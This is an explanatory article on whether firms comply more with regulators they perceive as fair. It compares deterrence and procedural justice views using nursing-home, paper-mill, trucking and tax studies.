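# Perceived fairness of regulators and compliance by firms

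## What it means for a regulator to be fair and for a firm to comply

A regulator is a public body that enforces rules on firms, such as rules on how a nursing home must care for its residents or how a mine must protect its workers. No regulator can watch every firm all the time, so it relies heavily on firms following the rules when nobody is checking. Researchers in law, psychology and criminology have long argued over how regulators should behave to get firms to comply, and part of that debate is about fairness.

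When inspectors make an unannounced visit to an American nursing home and find a lapse in care, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees homes taking public money, has two procedures for responding. *Revisions to State Operations Manual (SOM), Chapter 7* (2026) describes them. Under "opportunity to correct", the home writes a plan with its own steps and dates, officials approve it, and penalties follow only if the lapse persists. Under "no opportunity to correct", penalties begin at once. Even when no resident is in immediate danger, a fine can run from $50 to $3,000 a day before adjustment for inflation. The choice of procedure depends on how serious the lapse is and on the home's record. For instance, a home loses its chance to correct if the lapse has caused or is likely to cause a death or serious injury, or if inspectors have found actual harm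 to residents in two successive rounds of inspection.

However the visit goes, the home's manager will form an opinion of how the inspectors behaved. Does that opinion affect the care residents get afterwards? More generally, do firms comply more when their managers think the regulator treats them fairly?

### Compliance and its measurement

Compliance means doing what a rule requires. Parker and Nielsen (2017), in *Compliance*, call this the objectivist sense and distinguish it from an interpretivist sense, in which compliance is a process where firms and officials work out together what a rule means as they apply it. Counting violations requires the objectivist sense. Even in that sense, a firm can comply without achieving the rule's purpose, as when a factory installs the filter the law demands but the river stays dirty.

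Researchers measure compliance using inspectors' scores, recorded outcomes such as injuries, or firms' own reports. All of these measures have biases, which are a problem for studies of perceived fairness because a manager's good relations with a regulator could improve the measure without changing the firm's conduct.

Inspection scores are the measure of compliance closest to what the rule requires. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996) used them in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* to study nursing homes in Australia. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on 31 standards, for a total score from 0 to 31. They then met the staff to discuss the ratings, sometimes going back for more information, and the meeting ended with a plan of action for any standards the home had not met.

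The bias can enter at that meeting. A manager who argues well may talk the inspectors into a better rating, and will then feel listened to and look more compliant on paper, while the residents notice no difference. Makkai and Braithwaite concede that this rival reading is "obvious and strong". They answer that when independent inspectors rated the same 50 homes, the reliability of the scores was between .93 and .96, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is good evidence that the ratings were not widely negotiable, but weaker evidence against a small bias, since inspectors could concede a standard or two in some homes and barely lower that figure.

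Recorded outcomes don't depend on an inspector's judgement, but the firm often keeps the records. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG), used hospital claims to find nursing-home residents who had fallen and suffered a major injury, then looked for the same falls in the homes' own assessments. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls, so a researcher who took those rates at face value would have ranked some of the poorest reporters among the safest homes. Enforcement style could plausibly distort such records too. If homes hide falls from a regulator they fear and admit them to one they trust, homes will appear to have more falls under the trusted regulator.

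Self-reports cost little to collect and cover things that no inspector sees, but people adjust their answers to look better. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe a telephone survey in Chicago that asked 1,575 residents whether they had ever taken inexpensive items from a shop without paying. All of them answered "never". For the next round, the researchers added finer steps at the "never" end of the scale, which produced some variation. A manager answering for a company has at least as much reason to be discreet. When the same manager rates both the regulator's fairness and the firm's compliance, a cheerful or cautious person will also tend to rate both highly, so the two ratings will correlate even if fairness and compliance don't affect each other.

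Rorie and van Rooij (2022), in *Measuring Compliance*, conclude that every method involves such trade-offs and that researchers do best to combine several. A link between fairness and compliance is more credible when it appears in inspectors' scores or outside records as well as in managers' own answers.

### The six facets of procedural justice

Procedural justice is fairness in how an authority makes decisions and treats people, rather than fairness of the result. The modern research began with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who argued in 1975 that people in a legal dispute care about control over both the presentation of evidence and the final decision. Gerald Leventhal proposed a longer list of six criteria in 1980. Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, combined the two schemes and tested them with 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts.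 Makkai and Braithwaite then applied the six criteria to business regulation, roughly as follows.

| Facet | Meaning | Example from business |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The regulator treats similar firms alike | Two quarries with the same unguarded conveyor belt get the same order |
| Accuracy | The regulator does what it takes to get the decision right | An inspector tests the water at the outlet before citing a plant for pollution |
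| Correctability | A firm can have a mistake put right | A company can take a disputed tax bill to someone other than the official who issued it |
| Voice | A firm can put its case and influence the decision | Inspectors hear a nursing home's staff before they settle the ratings |
| Impartiality | The regulator shows no bias or favouritism | An inspector who owns shares in a competitor steps aside |
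| Respect for rights | The regulator keeps to proper standards of conduct | Investigators copy only the files that the law lets them see |

Leventhal called voice "representation", and Makkai and Braithwaite call it "control". Most researchers in this field call respect for rights "ethicality", and it is the vaguest item on the list. Tyler measured it by asking whether officials had been polite and whether they had shown concern for the person's rights. Makkai and Braithwaite kept only the question about rights because they considered politeness a different thing. Their data support the distinction, since managers' ratings of the inspectors' courtesy correlated at only .17 with their ratings of respect for rights.

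The importance of each facet of fairness also varies by setting. Earlier studies had mostly ranked consistency highest, but in Tyler's interviews it made no independent difference, while officials' honesty and their evident effort to be fair did. Which criteria mattered depended on the kind of encounter and hardly at all on the kind of person. Findings about citizens may therefore not apply to firms, since a traffic stop and a factory inspection are very different encounters.

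Some procedures serve several facets of fairness at once. An American nursing home facing certain fines is offered a free independent review of the inspectors' findings and has 10 days from receiving the offer to request it. The home can make its case in writing, online or face to face, and the review should finish within 60 days. CMS requires reviewers to have no conflict of interest. Possible conflicts include a job with the home or the state agency in the past year, or a relative who lives or works in the home. The review therefore offers correctability, voice and some protection against bias. However, the reviewer only makes a recommendation, and if the state agency disagrees, CMS officials who took no part in the inspection make the final decision.

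### Fair, favourable, lenient, legitimate

Whether managers call a regulator fair depends partly on whether they get what they want, but less than one might suspect. In Tyler's Chicago data, people with better outcomes rated both the outcome and the procedure as fairer, but the average correlation was a moderate .34. Tyler's *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience* used interviews with people facing traffic and misdemeanour charges to compare the influence of case outcomes and perceived fairness directly. Once perceived fairness was in the analysis, winning or losing the case explained nothing more about attitudes to judges and courts.

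The separation was sharper among the Australian nursing homes. A home's rating at the first inspection had practically no correlation (.01) with its manager's satisfaction with the regulatory programme, and its rating at the second had a weak one (.15). Perceived procedural justice correlated with satisfaction at .54. Satisfaction is an attitude, however, and a satisfied manager may or may not run a more compliant home.

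Fairness is also separate from leniency. An inspector can be strict and still be fair, by citing every breach, listening to the manager's explanation and holding other homes to the same standard. If an inspector leniently overlooks a blocked fire exit because the owner is an old friend, that is unfair, and a competitor that paid to clear its own exits has good reason to be angry. Under the American procedures, too, an immediate fine can follow a scrupulous investigation and carry a right of review. A plan of correction sounds gentler, but CMS can also impose a "directed" plan, in which officials decide what the home must do, and a manager might well find that more high-handed than a fine.

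Legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and that people should obey it. Tyler and Mentovich describe it as having two parts, a felt obligation to obey and a feeling of trust and confidence in the authority, and they argue that fair procedures help to build both. Perceived fairness is still distinct from legitimacy. A mine owner may think the inspector is fair but believe that the government has no right to inspect mines, or may accept the agency's authority but think it carried out a particular inspection unfairly.

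Perceived fairness is how fair a firm's managers judge the regulator's procedures and conduct to be, whatever an outsider would say. Managers can judge a regulator to be less fair or more fair than it is. Australian inspectors agreed closely with one another when they rated the same home, yet only about half of the managers thought that inspection teams did their job consistently. Parker and Nielsen note that firms can likewise experience a programme of educational visits as heavy-handed and unnecessary inspection. An agency could also try to look fair with little effort, by holding consultations and ignoring the results. Lind and Arndt (2016) warn against this in *Perceived Fairness and Regulatory Policy*, a review of research on citizens' dealings with government. They found that voice, respect and explanations do make people feel fairly treated, but that people who discover the fairness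 was faked tend to react very badly.

### Whose opinion counts inside a firm

Tyler studied individuals, and a driver who resents the police also decides whether to speed. In a company, the person the inspector treats well or badly may have little say over what the company does. A plant manager meets the inspectors. A compliance officer, who is responsible for seeing that the firm obeys the law, corresponds with the agency and reports to senior managers. The chief executive controls the money and may never meet an inspector. An expensive repair can still go unfunded if only the plant manager thinks well of the regulator, and the night shift can still skip its checks if only the chief executive does.

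Makkai and Braithwaite dealt with this by studying small organisations and questioning the director of nursing, who acted as the home's chief executive. Even there, the director was an imperfect stand-in for the firm. Of the 341 homes that inspectors visited a second time, mostly 18 to 20 months after the first visit, 103 had changed director in between. The director was also not always the owner. Early in the programme, the inspectors' report went to the proprietor, who passed it on.

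There are other reasons why a firm may not act on a manager's feelings. Parker and Nielsen offer regulators a checklist of fourteen questions about why firms comply, one of which concerns respect for the regulator. Others concern the cost of compliance, whether the firm knows about the rule and agrees with it, and whether its way of making money leaves time for compliance. A manager who admires the inspector may lack the staff to do what the inspector asks. A rich firm finds it easier to comply, but also easier to game the law or fight the agency.

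These considerations suggest that perceived fairness is more weakly linked to compliance in firms than in individuals, at least in large firms. But an organisation can sometimes make a manager's resentment more harmful, because the manager can take it out on other people. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told Makkai and Braithwaite that an owner who thought a fine unfair would "spite the bureaucrats by cutting the meat and eggs expenditure". A trade association has an interest in persuading researchers that fines backfire, but an owner could plausibly react this way, and the cuts would harm residents.

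### Punishing and persuading

Stories of this kind contributed to a dispute in the 1980s over whether regulators should punish firms or persuade them. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan's *Going by the Book* (1982) was about "regulatory unreasonableness". Braithwaite's *To Punish or Persuade* (1985) dealt with safety in coal mines, and David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compared British and American environmental policy. Makkai and Braithwaite cite all three for observations of managers whose sense of unjust treatment had undermined their firms' commitment to comply. In the opposing model, firms decide by weighing likely gains and penalties, and managers' feelings about how they have been treated play no part.

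According to the deterrence view, firms comply when the expected penalty, given the chance of being caught, exceeds the gain from a violation. The procedural justice view is that fair treatment leads managers to see the regulator as legitimate, which makes their firms willing to comply even when nobody is checking. The theory of responsive regulation holds that regulators should begin with persuasion, then escalate or relax according to the firm's conduct, along an "enforcement pyramid" with rare, severe sanctions at the top. Sceptics of partnership between regulators and firms reply that it mainly benefits the firms, and that a regulator on close terms with an industry risks capture, in which it comes to serve the industry instead of the public.

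## The view that firms comply only when violations cost more

The deterrence view, the simplest of the four, is the economists' account of why firms obey rules. In 1984, Robert Kagan and John Scholz called firms that decide purely by cost "amoral calculators".

This view comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) argued that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits, so economists need no special theory of the criminal mind. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion and other white-collar crime as well as robbery. The argument doesn't assume that offenders know the exact odds or calculate quickly.

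### The expected cost of a violation

Applied to a firm, the rule is that it complies when

cost of compliance < probability of detection × probability of punishment once detected × penalty

Suppose a factory would have to spend $50,000 a year to treat its waste water properly. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance each year that inspectors will find out and a 50% chance that they will then fine it $200,000. The expected cost of violating is 0.10 × 0.50 × $200,000, or $10,000 a year. The factory saves $40,000 a year on average by polluting, so it pollutes. The table shows how much each term would have to change, with the others fixed, to reverse the decision.

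| Term | Now | Value at which the factory complies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of detection | 10% | More than 50% |
| Probability of punishment once detected | 50% | None: even at 100%, the expected cost is only $20,000 |
| Fine | $200,000 | More than $1 million |
| Cost of compliance | $50,000 | Less than $10,000 |

Fining every violator it caught would not be enough for an agency to change this factory's decision. It would also have to inspect far more often, raise the fine more than fivefold or make compliance much cheaper, perhaps with free technical advice. Smaller changes can add up, though. With a 20% chance of detection, certain punishment and a $400,000 fine, the expected cost of a violation is $80,000.

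Doubling the fine raises the expected cost of a violation as much as doubling the chance of detection, but detection requires paying inspectors, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and fine those few heavily. But judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and offenders may not give equal weight to the chance of punishment and its severity. People with experience of the courts commonly believe that a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher sentence, which by Becker's reasoning would mean that offenders enjoy risk.

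Firms may be different. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* presented hypothetical choices to environmental managers at businesses subject to the US Clean Water Act. The managers responded equally to a larger fine and a more likely one, as risk-neutral people would. However, their answers were also influenced by their facilities' attitudes to environmental protection, which the formula does not obviously account for.

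### Deterring the punished firm and its rivals

A fine can deter the firm that pays it (specific deterrence) and other firms that hear about it (general deterrence). An agency with few inspectors depends on general deterrence because most firms will go for years without a fine.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, measured both effects in the American pulp and paper industry. They reasoned that a mill can't be sure how strict its regulator is, so it learns from what happens to its neighbours. Their data covered 217 large mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of organic waste and suspended solids every month, so violations were revealed even without an inspection. They estimated how a mill's chance of exceeding its limits changed when the regulator had recently fined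 that mill, or any mill in the same state. They controlled for each mill's average record and size, the state, the year and the season.

One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this came through the regulator's reputation, which accounted for a fall of 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. The fined mill improved only slightly more than its neighbours, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 44 formal orders and notices that regulators issued without a fine had no detectable effect. Only a little over 2% of mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds cut amounts to one or two mills in every hundred.

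The estimate is based on only 24 fines, from eight of the authorities. But a crude comparison of years that followed a fine with other years gave a similar fall of 62%, so the result doesn't depend on the details of the statistical model. The use of self-reports is a more serious worry, since mills might respond to a fine by hiding violations instead of preventing them. Shimshack and Ward checked whether mills reported more violations when an inspector was present and found no sign of it, even in the year after a fine. It is harder to rule out that states that had begun to fine mills were also getting stricter in ways the data missed, such as warning mills by telephone.

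A rival's fine might also matter for reasons other than fear. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, surveyed 233 firms in industries where the US Environmental Protection Agency had recently announced a severe penalty. In one case, an executive at a Denver electroplating company received a 12-month sentence after letting toxic metals flow into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. Only 42% of respondents recognised the case from their own industry, but 89% could recall some penalty against another firm, and 63% said they had taken some action on compliance after hearing of one. Most of the firms were already complying, and Thornton and colleagues concluded that the news mainly reminded them to check their own procedures and reassured them that competitors who cheated would gain no advantage.

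Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, thought that about 20% of people would obey any regulation, about 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would go along with it as long as the government caught and punished the 5%.

Reassuring firms that their competitors must also comply brings deterrence close to fairness. A firm that has paid for its own filters wants the regulator to hold its competitors to the same rule, and this consistency is one facet of procedural justice. But an economist can explain the wish without mentioning fairness, because a firm that buys filters alone loses business, whereas competitors who all have to buy them can all raise their prices to cover the cost.

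### Why fairness has no role of its own

The formula contains no term for fairness. Two inspectors might find the same breach and impose the same fine, one after hearing the manager out and the other after shouting. According to the deterrence view, the firm's next decision will be the same in both cases, because neither the fine nor the odds of being caught have changed.

Some facets of procedural justice still matter on this view, but only because they affect a firm's chance of being fined. If the regulator in the waste-water example also made mistakes, a compliant factory might face a 2% chance each year of a $200,000 fine, or an expected fine of $4,000. Complying would then reduce the factory's expected fines by only $6,000 instead of $10,000. This would weaken its incentive to comply whether or not anyone felt unfairly treated.

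Someone who holds this view can also explain why managers who call the regulator fair might run more compliant firms. Compliant firms are seldom fined, so their managers have little to resent and think well of the regulator as a result. Or the inspector may overlook breaches, so the manager calls the inspector fair and the firm's record looks clean because the breaches weren't recorded. In the Australian nursing homes, inspectors' ratings had little or no connection with managers' satisfaction, which is some evidence against both explanations. They may still hold where more money is at stake. A convincing test would compare firms with similar records and penalties, and see whether those whose managers have a better opinion of the regulator go on to comply more.

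Becker's version of the theory leaves room for fairness to affect compliance. In addition to the probability and size of punishment, Becker included a variable for everything else that affects the number of offences, including a person's willingness to break the law, and accepted that education might make people more law-abiding. Fair treatment might do the same. An economist who accepts this is close to the procedural justice view, while one who doesn't has to explain compliance by what violations cost.

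### The puzzle of low fines

This view is hard to reconcile with the many firms that comply even though the fines they can expect are low. The paper mills are an example. Regulators imposed 24 fines, averaging $48,000, against 423 recorded violations. The mills reported their own discharges, so detection was close to certain, but the chance of a fine was only about 6% and the expected fine was about $2,700 per violation. Controlling a single kind of pollution has cost pulp mills millions of dollars, yet about 98% of the mills kept within their limits in an average month.

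Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, collect other cases. In a group of 113 American paper mills, the mills were out of compliance only 16% of the time, though each was inspected about once a year. All 16 large pulp mills in their earlier research discharged well below their legal limits, and several had paid to reduce smells that no regulation covered. In most of the Australian nursing homes, compliance had almost no correlation with how likely or severe managers thought punishment would be.

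Defenders of the economic view have several replies. Besides a fine, a violation can bring bad publicity, worse relations with the regulator and heavier penalties next time. Some firms aim well below the legal limit to leave a margin of error. Managers may also overestimate the danger of being punished. Electroplaters, for example, have told researchers that violators eventually get caught and that the penalty could put them out of business. Shimshack and Ward found that even rare fines can have large effects, and wondered why regulators didn't impose them more often.

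Each of these replies is reasonable, but together they make the theory harder to test. If embarrassment, exaggerated fears and a guilty conscience all count as costs of a violation, it becomes true by definition that firms comply only when violations cost more.

### Firms that nobody is watching

If legal penalties are too small to explain compliance, public pressure might explain the rest, at least for a large mill with neighbours and campaigners watching it. Thornton and colleagues therefore studied firms that attract little attention. In 2006 they interviewed managers at 16 small and medium-sized trucking companies, eight in California and eight in Texas. Diesel exhaust contributes to lung disease, heart disease and cancer, but neither state then required private trucking companies to replace their old engines, and a new truck could cost $150,000. No community or environmental group had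 ever singled out any of the 16 over its environmental record. When asked what harm the industry did, only two managers mentioned respiratory illness and one mentioned cancer.

The companies' emissions differed more than twentyfold, and the reasons were almost entirely commercial. Companies with long routes bought newer, cleaner trucks because a breakdown far from home is expensive. Those with excellent maintenance did it to lower fuel bills, make their trucks more reliable or keep old ones running longer. All of them bought the cheapest diesel that the law allowed, and none of the Texan companies used a state subsidy for cleaner fuel. The one clear exception was an owner who had invested in natural-gas trucks partly out of environmental conviction, with outside funding for half the cost of a fuelling station.

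Thornton and colleagues conclude that small firms in such markets are unlikely to take the environment into account unless regulators make them fear punishment and so assure them that their competitors will have to pay as well. However, the companies had no rule on engines to break, so the interviews are good evidence that goodwill and public pressure didn't replace regulation, but weaker evidence about how truckers treat the rules they do have. The companies' reports of speeding bear on that more directly. California limited trucks to 55 miles an hour on most highways, and seven of the eight Californian companies reported driving faster, while the eighth worked a route that was too congested for speeding.

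### How executives are paid

People make a firm's decisions, and their pay affects what they could personally gain from a violation. An executive with a large shareholding may profit if skipped safety work lifts this year's earnings, and the fine may not arrive until years later. The same shareholding could make the executive more careful, since a scandal would lower the share price.

In *The link between executive remuneration incentives and regulatory noncompliance*, Bouwmeester and Matthaei (2026) tried to find out which effect is stronger. They matched executives' pay to the number of fines that US agencies imposed each year on 684 listed companies, all of which had been fined at least once since 2000. When the share of pay linked to equity rose by a fifth, such as from 40% to 48%, the number of fines rose by 16.5%. But once they controlled for changes that affected all companies in the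 same year, the association was only about a fifth as large and no longer statistically significant. Equity pay grew for most of the period, so its effect is hard to separate from other trends, such as changes in enforcement.

Other results held after that adjustment. Companies received more fines when their executives' wealth depended more on the share price, and fewer when salaries were high relative to the company's assets. The salary result may partly reflect company size, because larger companies receive more fines and salary alone had no significant association with fines. The share-price result fits the economic view better, since it suggests that violations increase when executives have more to gain. The evidence is still indirect, because Bouwmeester and Matthaei could count only the violations that regulators caught and fined. Most of those fines also fell on subsidiaries, often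 over employment, pollution or safety, which managers well below the chief executive usually handle.

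## The view that fair treatment makes firms willing to comply

On the procedural justice view, two inspectors who find the same breach and impose the same fine can get different levels of compliance afterwards if one hears the manager out and the other shouts. Murphy (2017) explains the reasoning in *Regulatory Theory*. Australian taxpayers often paid what they owed even though the odds of detection and the penalties were low, so fear of punishment can't fully explain their compliance. Tyler argued that people obey authorities they regard as legitimate, even when they dislike a particular law, and that fair treatment builds legitimacy. This appeals to regulators because they can seldom change an unpopular law but can change how they treat people.

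Applied to firms, the argument has four premises:

1. When officials act fairly, managers notice and judge the regulator to be fair.
2. Managers who judge the regulator to be fair are more likely to see it as legitimate.
3. When managers see the regulator as legitimate, their company more often decides to comply, even where nobody is likely to check.
4. The company's decision changes what happens on site.

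If all four hold, a regulator can raise compliance without more inspectors or larger fines.

### From the inspector's visit to the factory floor

Managers can easily tell whether an inspector is polite and listens, but other aspects of fairness are harder to see. Almost half of the directors in the Australian nursing homes had no opinion on whether the regulator would correct its mistakes. Makkai and Braithwaite thought this was probably because the directors had no experience of appealing. A company's lawyers may also keep it from using its rights. According to *Regulatory Pluralism*, firms choose lawyers who have good relations with the regulator, and those lawyers may leave procedural safeguards unused to protect the relationship.

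There are two main explanations of why fair treatment matters to people. Thibaut and Walker thought that people value having a say because it helps them get the result they want. Later researchers argued that respectful treatment tells people they are valued members of the group the authority represents, which leads them to identify with the group and adopt its norms, including the norm of obeying the law. The second explanation fits nursing homes quite well, since the director of nursing and at least one of the inspectors belong to the same profession, but it is less clear what group a chemical company's lawyer and a pollution inspector share.

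Managers may also judge a regulator mainly by its results. Murphy cites research by Justice Tankebe in Ghana, where corruption among officials is widespread. People there were more likely to see authorities as legitimate if the authorities were effective, and procedural justice made little difference. Firms that want their competitors held to the same rules may also care more about a regulator's effectiveness than its procedures. Some of the evidence that fairness builds legitimacy may be circular, because surveys often measure the two with overlapping questions.

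A taxpayer who feels obliged to pay can do so, but a plant manager who feels obliged to comply usually needs money from someone more senior. The third premise is therefore most plausible in small firms, where the person who deals with the regulator also controls the budget.

A firm that sincerely decides to comply can still fail if its staff don't know how. An article from the IIRP, a graduate school for restorative practices, reports Ann Jenkins's finding that nursing-home managers' confidence in their own abilities predicted later compliance. Staff may also fall into ritualism, which means going through the motions of compliance while losing sight of the rule's purpose. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) describes an American home that officials had required to set goals in residents' care plans. Staff chose goals that were easy to meet, such as a resident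 smoking in their room on only three days a week, while almost every aspect of care in the home had major problems.

The whole chain could be weak even if each link is fairly strong. Suppose that each of the four links has a correlation of .5, which is high for social research, and that officials' conduct affects compliance in no other way. In a simple linear model, the correlation between officials' conduct and what happens on site is then .5 × .5 × .5 × .5, or about .06. Researchers would need data on about 2,000 firms to have a good chance of detecting this effect, so a study of a few hundred could easily miss it. But a regulator might also wonder whether such a small effect was worth much effort.

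### How resentment turns into resistance

Unfair treatment may affect compliance more directly, because angry people can retaliate without first reconsidering whether the regulator is legitimate. Murphy argues that unfair treatment threatens people's sense of their standing in a group, and that the resulting anger can lead to defiance and further violations.

In *Going by the book*, first published in 1982, Bardach and Kagan (2002) wrote about "regulatory unreasonableness" and the "perverse effects of legalism", the harm that officials do when they insist on the letter of a rule where it achieves little. In the 1970s, for example, the US workplace-safety agency often told factories to redesign their machinery when ear plugs or respirators would have cost far less. The agency's reason was that workers tend to leave such equipment off because it is inconvenient, but a manager who never heard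 this might well see the demand only as waste.

Bardach and Kagan wanted inspectors to use more discretion. This would avoid some pointless orders but make enforcement less consistent. An inspector who excuses one factory from a rule will seem unfair to the factory next door that had to follow it.

An American trade-association director predicted that an owner who was fined unfairly would cut the meat and eggs budget, leave profits and the administrator's salary alone, and blame officials for the harm to residents. Makkai and Braithwaite call this "passing on" resentment.

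If the story is true, it is hard to explain on the economic view. An owner who cared only about profit would already have cut the food budget as far as was profitable. The resentful owner must have held back until the fine seemed to justify the cuts. However, a home short of cash might cut food after any fine, fair or not.

Criminologists have a more exact account of when punishment backfires. Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, argued that a sanction can reduce offending, increase it or make no difference. Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, explain that Sherman expected an increase only when the offender sees the sanction as unfair and stigmatising, has weak bonds to society, and denies feeling shame. In Sherman's theory, offenders with strong bonds who think a sanction unfair will offend less if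 they accept the shame and about as much as before if they deny it.

These conditions suggest that defiance should be uncommon among established firms. A company with a good name, a licence to protect and long-standing customers has strong bonds, so even an unfair fine should improve its conduct or leave it unchanged. A small operator that officials already treat as a rogue is more likely to become defiant. But it is uncertain how well the theory applies to companies, because Bouffard and Piquero tested it on 212 men from Philadelphia who had come into contact with the police.

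Braithwaite (2018), who co-wrote the Australian nursing-home research, is more pessimistic about punishment and argues that defiance outweighs deterrence in most circumstances. The American paper mills are a counterexample, since violations there fell sharply after a fine, but the mills may have thought the fines were fair. Sherman (2014) concluded in *Experiments in criminal sanctions* that whether punishment will work or backfire remains largely unpredictable.

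People may also respond to a rule they resent by breaking a different one. After Australia replaced free university education with loans that graduates repaid through the tax system, those who thought the loans unjust retaliated against the tax office by claiming false expenses and hiding income. A study of loan repayments alone would not have detected this evasion.

### Motivational postures

Valerie Braithwaite, a social scientist who worked on the same nursing-home research, developed a theory of how people position themselves towards an authority. She identified five "motivational postures" in nursing homes and later found them in other areas, including tax, which she covers in *Defiance in Taxation and Governance* (2009).

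| Posture | Attitude to the regulator | Example from business |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Its work is worthwhile and we have a duty to support it | A quarry owner reports a hazard that inspectors missed |
| Capitulation | It is probably legitimate and we don't want trouble | The owner fixes whatever the inspector lists and nothing else |
| Resistance | It is doing its job badly or unfairly | The owner complains that inspectors ignore evidence |
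| Disengagement | It has nothing to do with us | The owner leaves its letters unopened |
| Game playing | Its rules are there to be beaten | The owner splits the firm in two to stay below a size limit |

People often mix these postures and move between them. In her chapter of *Regulatory Theory*, Valerie Braithwaite explains the shifts by the relative strength of three "selves". The moral self wants to be good and law-abiding, the grievance self feels oppressed, and the status-seeking self wants to get ahead. Resistance comes from a strong grievance self and a weak moral self. A disrespectful official can strengthen the grievance self and weaken the moral self. In disengagement and game playing, the status-seeking self is the strong one.

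Valerie Braithwaite regards resistance as a plea for fairness and respect, and thinks regulators can deal with it by making their procedures fairer. She doesn't think fairer procedures will win over people who are disengaged or playing games, because they have no respect for the regulator and expect none in return. Research has linked both postures to breaking the law, and she says regulators need credible enforcement and public support to deal with them.

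A regulator may find it hard to tell resistance from game playing. A company that sues may be angry about an unfair decision or may want to delay an expensive rule. *Administrative Law as a Business Strategy* (2025) points out that businesses in some large and powerful American industries routinely sue their regulators. More courteous inspections are unlikely to change this practice.

Legal resistance can also protect firms that had no part in it. The inspectors who visited the home with the trivial care goals thought it should probably close. But a lawyer in another case had recently given them such a hard time that they felt "washed out", and they took only weak action.

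### Information that inspectors can't find for themselves

Fair treatment may also help a regulator learn about problems early. In *Ethical Business Regulation*, a paper commissioned by a British government office, Hodges (2016) points out that the systems for keeping aircraft and medicines safe depend on people reporting errors, and that people won't volunteer information if they expect blame.

Suppose a factory discovers that it has been exceeding its discharge limit. If it expects a $50,000 fine for reporting this and a 10% chance of a $200,000 fine for keeping quiet, keeping quiet costs only $20,000 on average. If the regulator waives the fine for prompt disclosure, even a firm that cares only about money has a reason to report. The waiver is lenient rather than fair, but managers will rely on it only if they trust officials to keep their word. This argument for fair dealing is stronger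 than the four-link chain because it depends on managers finding the regulator predictable, not on their feeling a duty to obey it.

A good relationship may be even more useful where no rule exists yet. If a manufacturer notices a danger that lawmakers never considered, an inspector has no breach to cite and can only ask for cooperation. A manager is more likely to mention the danger to an inspector they know. In ANZSOG's *Why regulators need to get back on the beat* (2023), John and Valerie Braithwaite urged regulators to go back to meeting people in person, after the COVID-19 pandemic sped up the move away from it.

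Hodges builds on this argument to make a broader proposal, which he calls ethical business regulation. Since people make a company's decisions, he thinks regulators should try to influence their values and the culture they work in. A business would provide evidence that it deserves trust, such as reliable audits, satisfied customers and ways for staff to challenge doubtful decisions. In return, officials would respond to honest mistakes with analysis and advice, and match any sanction to the degree of moral blame. Such cooperation already exists on a small scale in Britain. For example, a trade federation of independent butchers works with a single local council, Horsham, to get authoritative guidance to its members.

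Hodges also says that enforcement policies should generally avoid deterrence, which he considers ineffective, harmful to learning and undemocratic. The fall in violations at the paper mills is evidence that deterrence can work, and he accepts that fear can be effective when people think they are very likely to be identified and embarrassed. His proposal also requires officials to tell well-meaning firms from those that only appear to be, and dishonest firms have a strong incentive to produce impressive evidence of their ethics. Hodges discloses funding from the reinsurer Swiss Re and the law firm CMS. Many of their clients are businesses, which would benefit from lighter penalties.

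### Profit, staff turnover and satisfaction

One objection is that firms exist to make money, so a manager's respect for the regulator will have little effect when compliance is expensive. Hodges answers that people's decisions also reflect their sense of right and wrong, their colleagues' behaviour and concern for their own reputation. This is convincing for cheap measures, such as keeping accurate records or answering a resident's call bell promptly, but less so for large costs in a competitive market. A more considerate regulator would probably not have persuaded many of the Californian and Texan trucking companies to buy cleaner trucks.

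Staff turnover is another difficulty, because a manager whom officials treated well may soon leave. At the rate seen in the Australian study, half of the nursing homes would have a new director within about three years. A defender of the procedural justice view can reply that a departing manager leaves behind routines and trained staff, and that managers across an industry share their opinions of the regulator. Turnover also removes managers with grudges. Still, a regulator that relies on goodwill has to keep earning it from new managers, which takes time it could spend on inspections.

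Satisfaction with a regulator is also different from obedience, and a manager may be satisfied because the regulator asks for little. Valerie Braithwaite accepts that liking an authority is different from deferring to it, and gives the example of someone who admires their supervisor but ignores the supervisor's career advice. Her theory concerns deference as well as liking, so a survey that finds managers pleased with their inspectors is weak evidence for the procedural justice view.

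### What proponents ask of regulators

Murphy notes that regulators should treat people fairly whether or not it improves compliance. Proponents mostly advise regulators to let firms have their say, give reasons for decisions, treat firms with respect and correct errors.

Voice means that officials hear a firm's case before deciding, then act on whatever is valid in it. Officials who meet a firm after they have made up their minds risk the backlash that Lind and Arndt describe. Giving reasons matters most when an order looks pointless, as it did to factories that had to replace machinery instead of handing out ear plugs.

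Officials can be respectful without overlooking violations. John Braithwaite's theory of reintegrative shaming recommends condemning the act without branding the person as bad. According to *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, Australian nursing homes improved after visits from teams that held this outlook and got worse after visits from teams with a more stigmatising outlook. Homes visited by tolerant teams fell in between.

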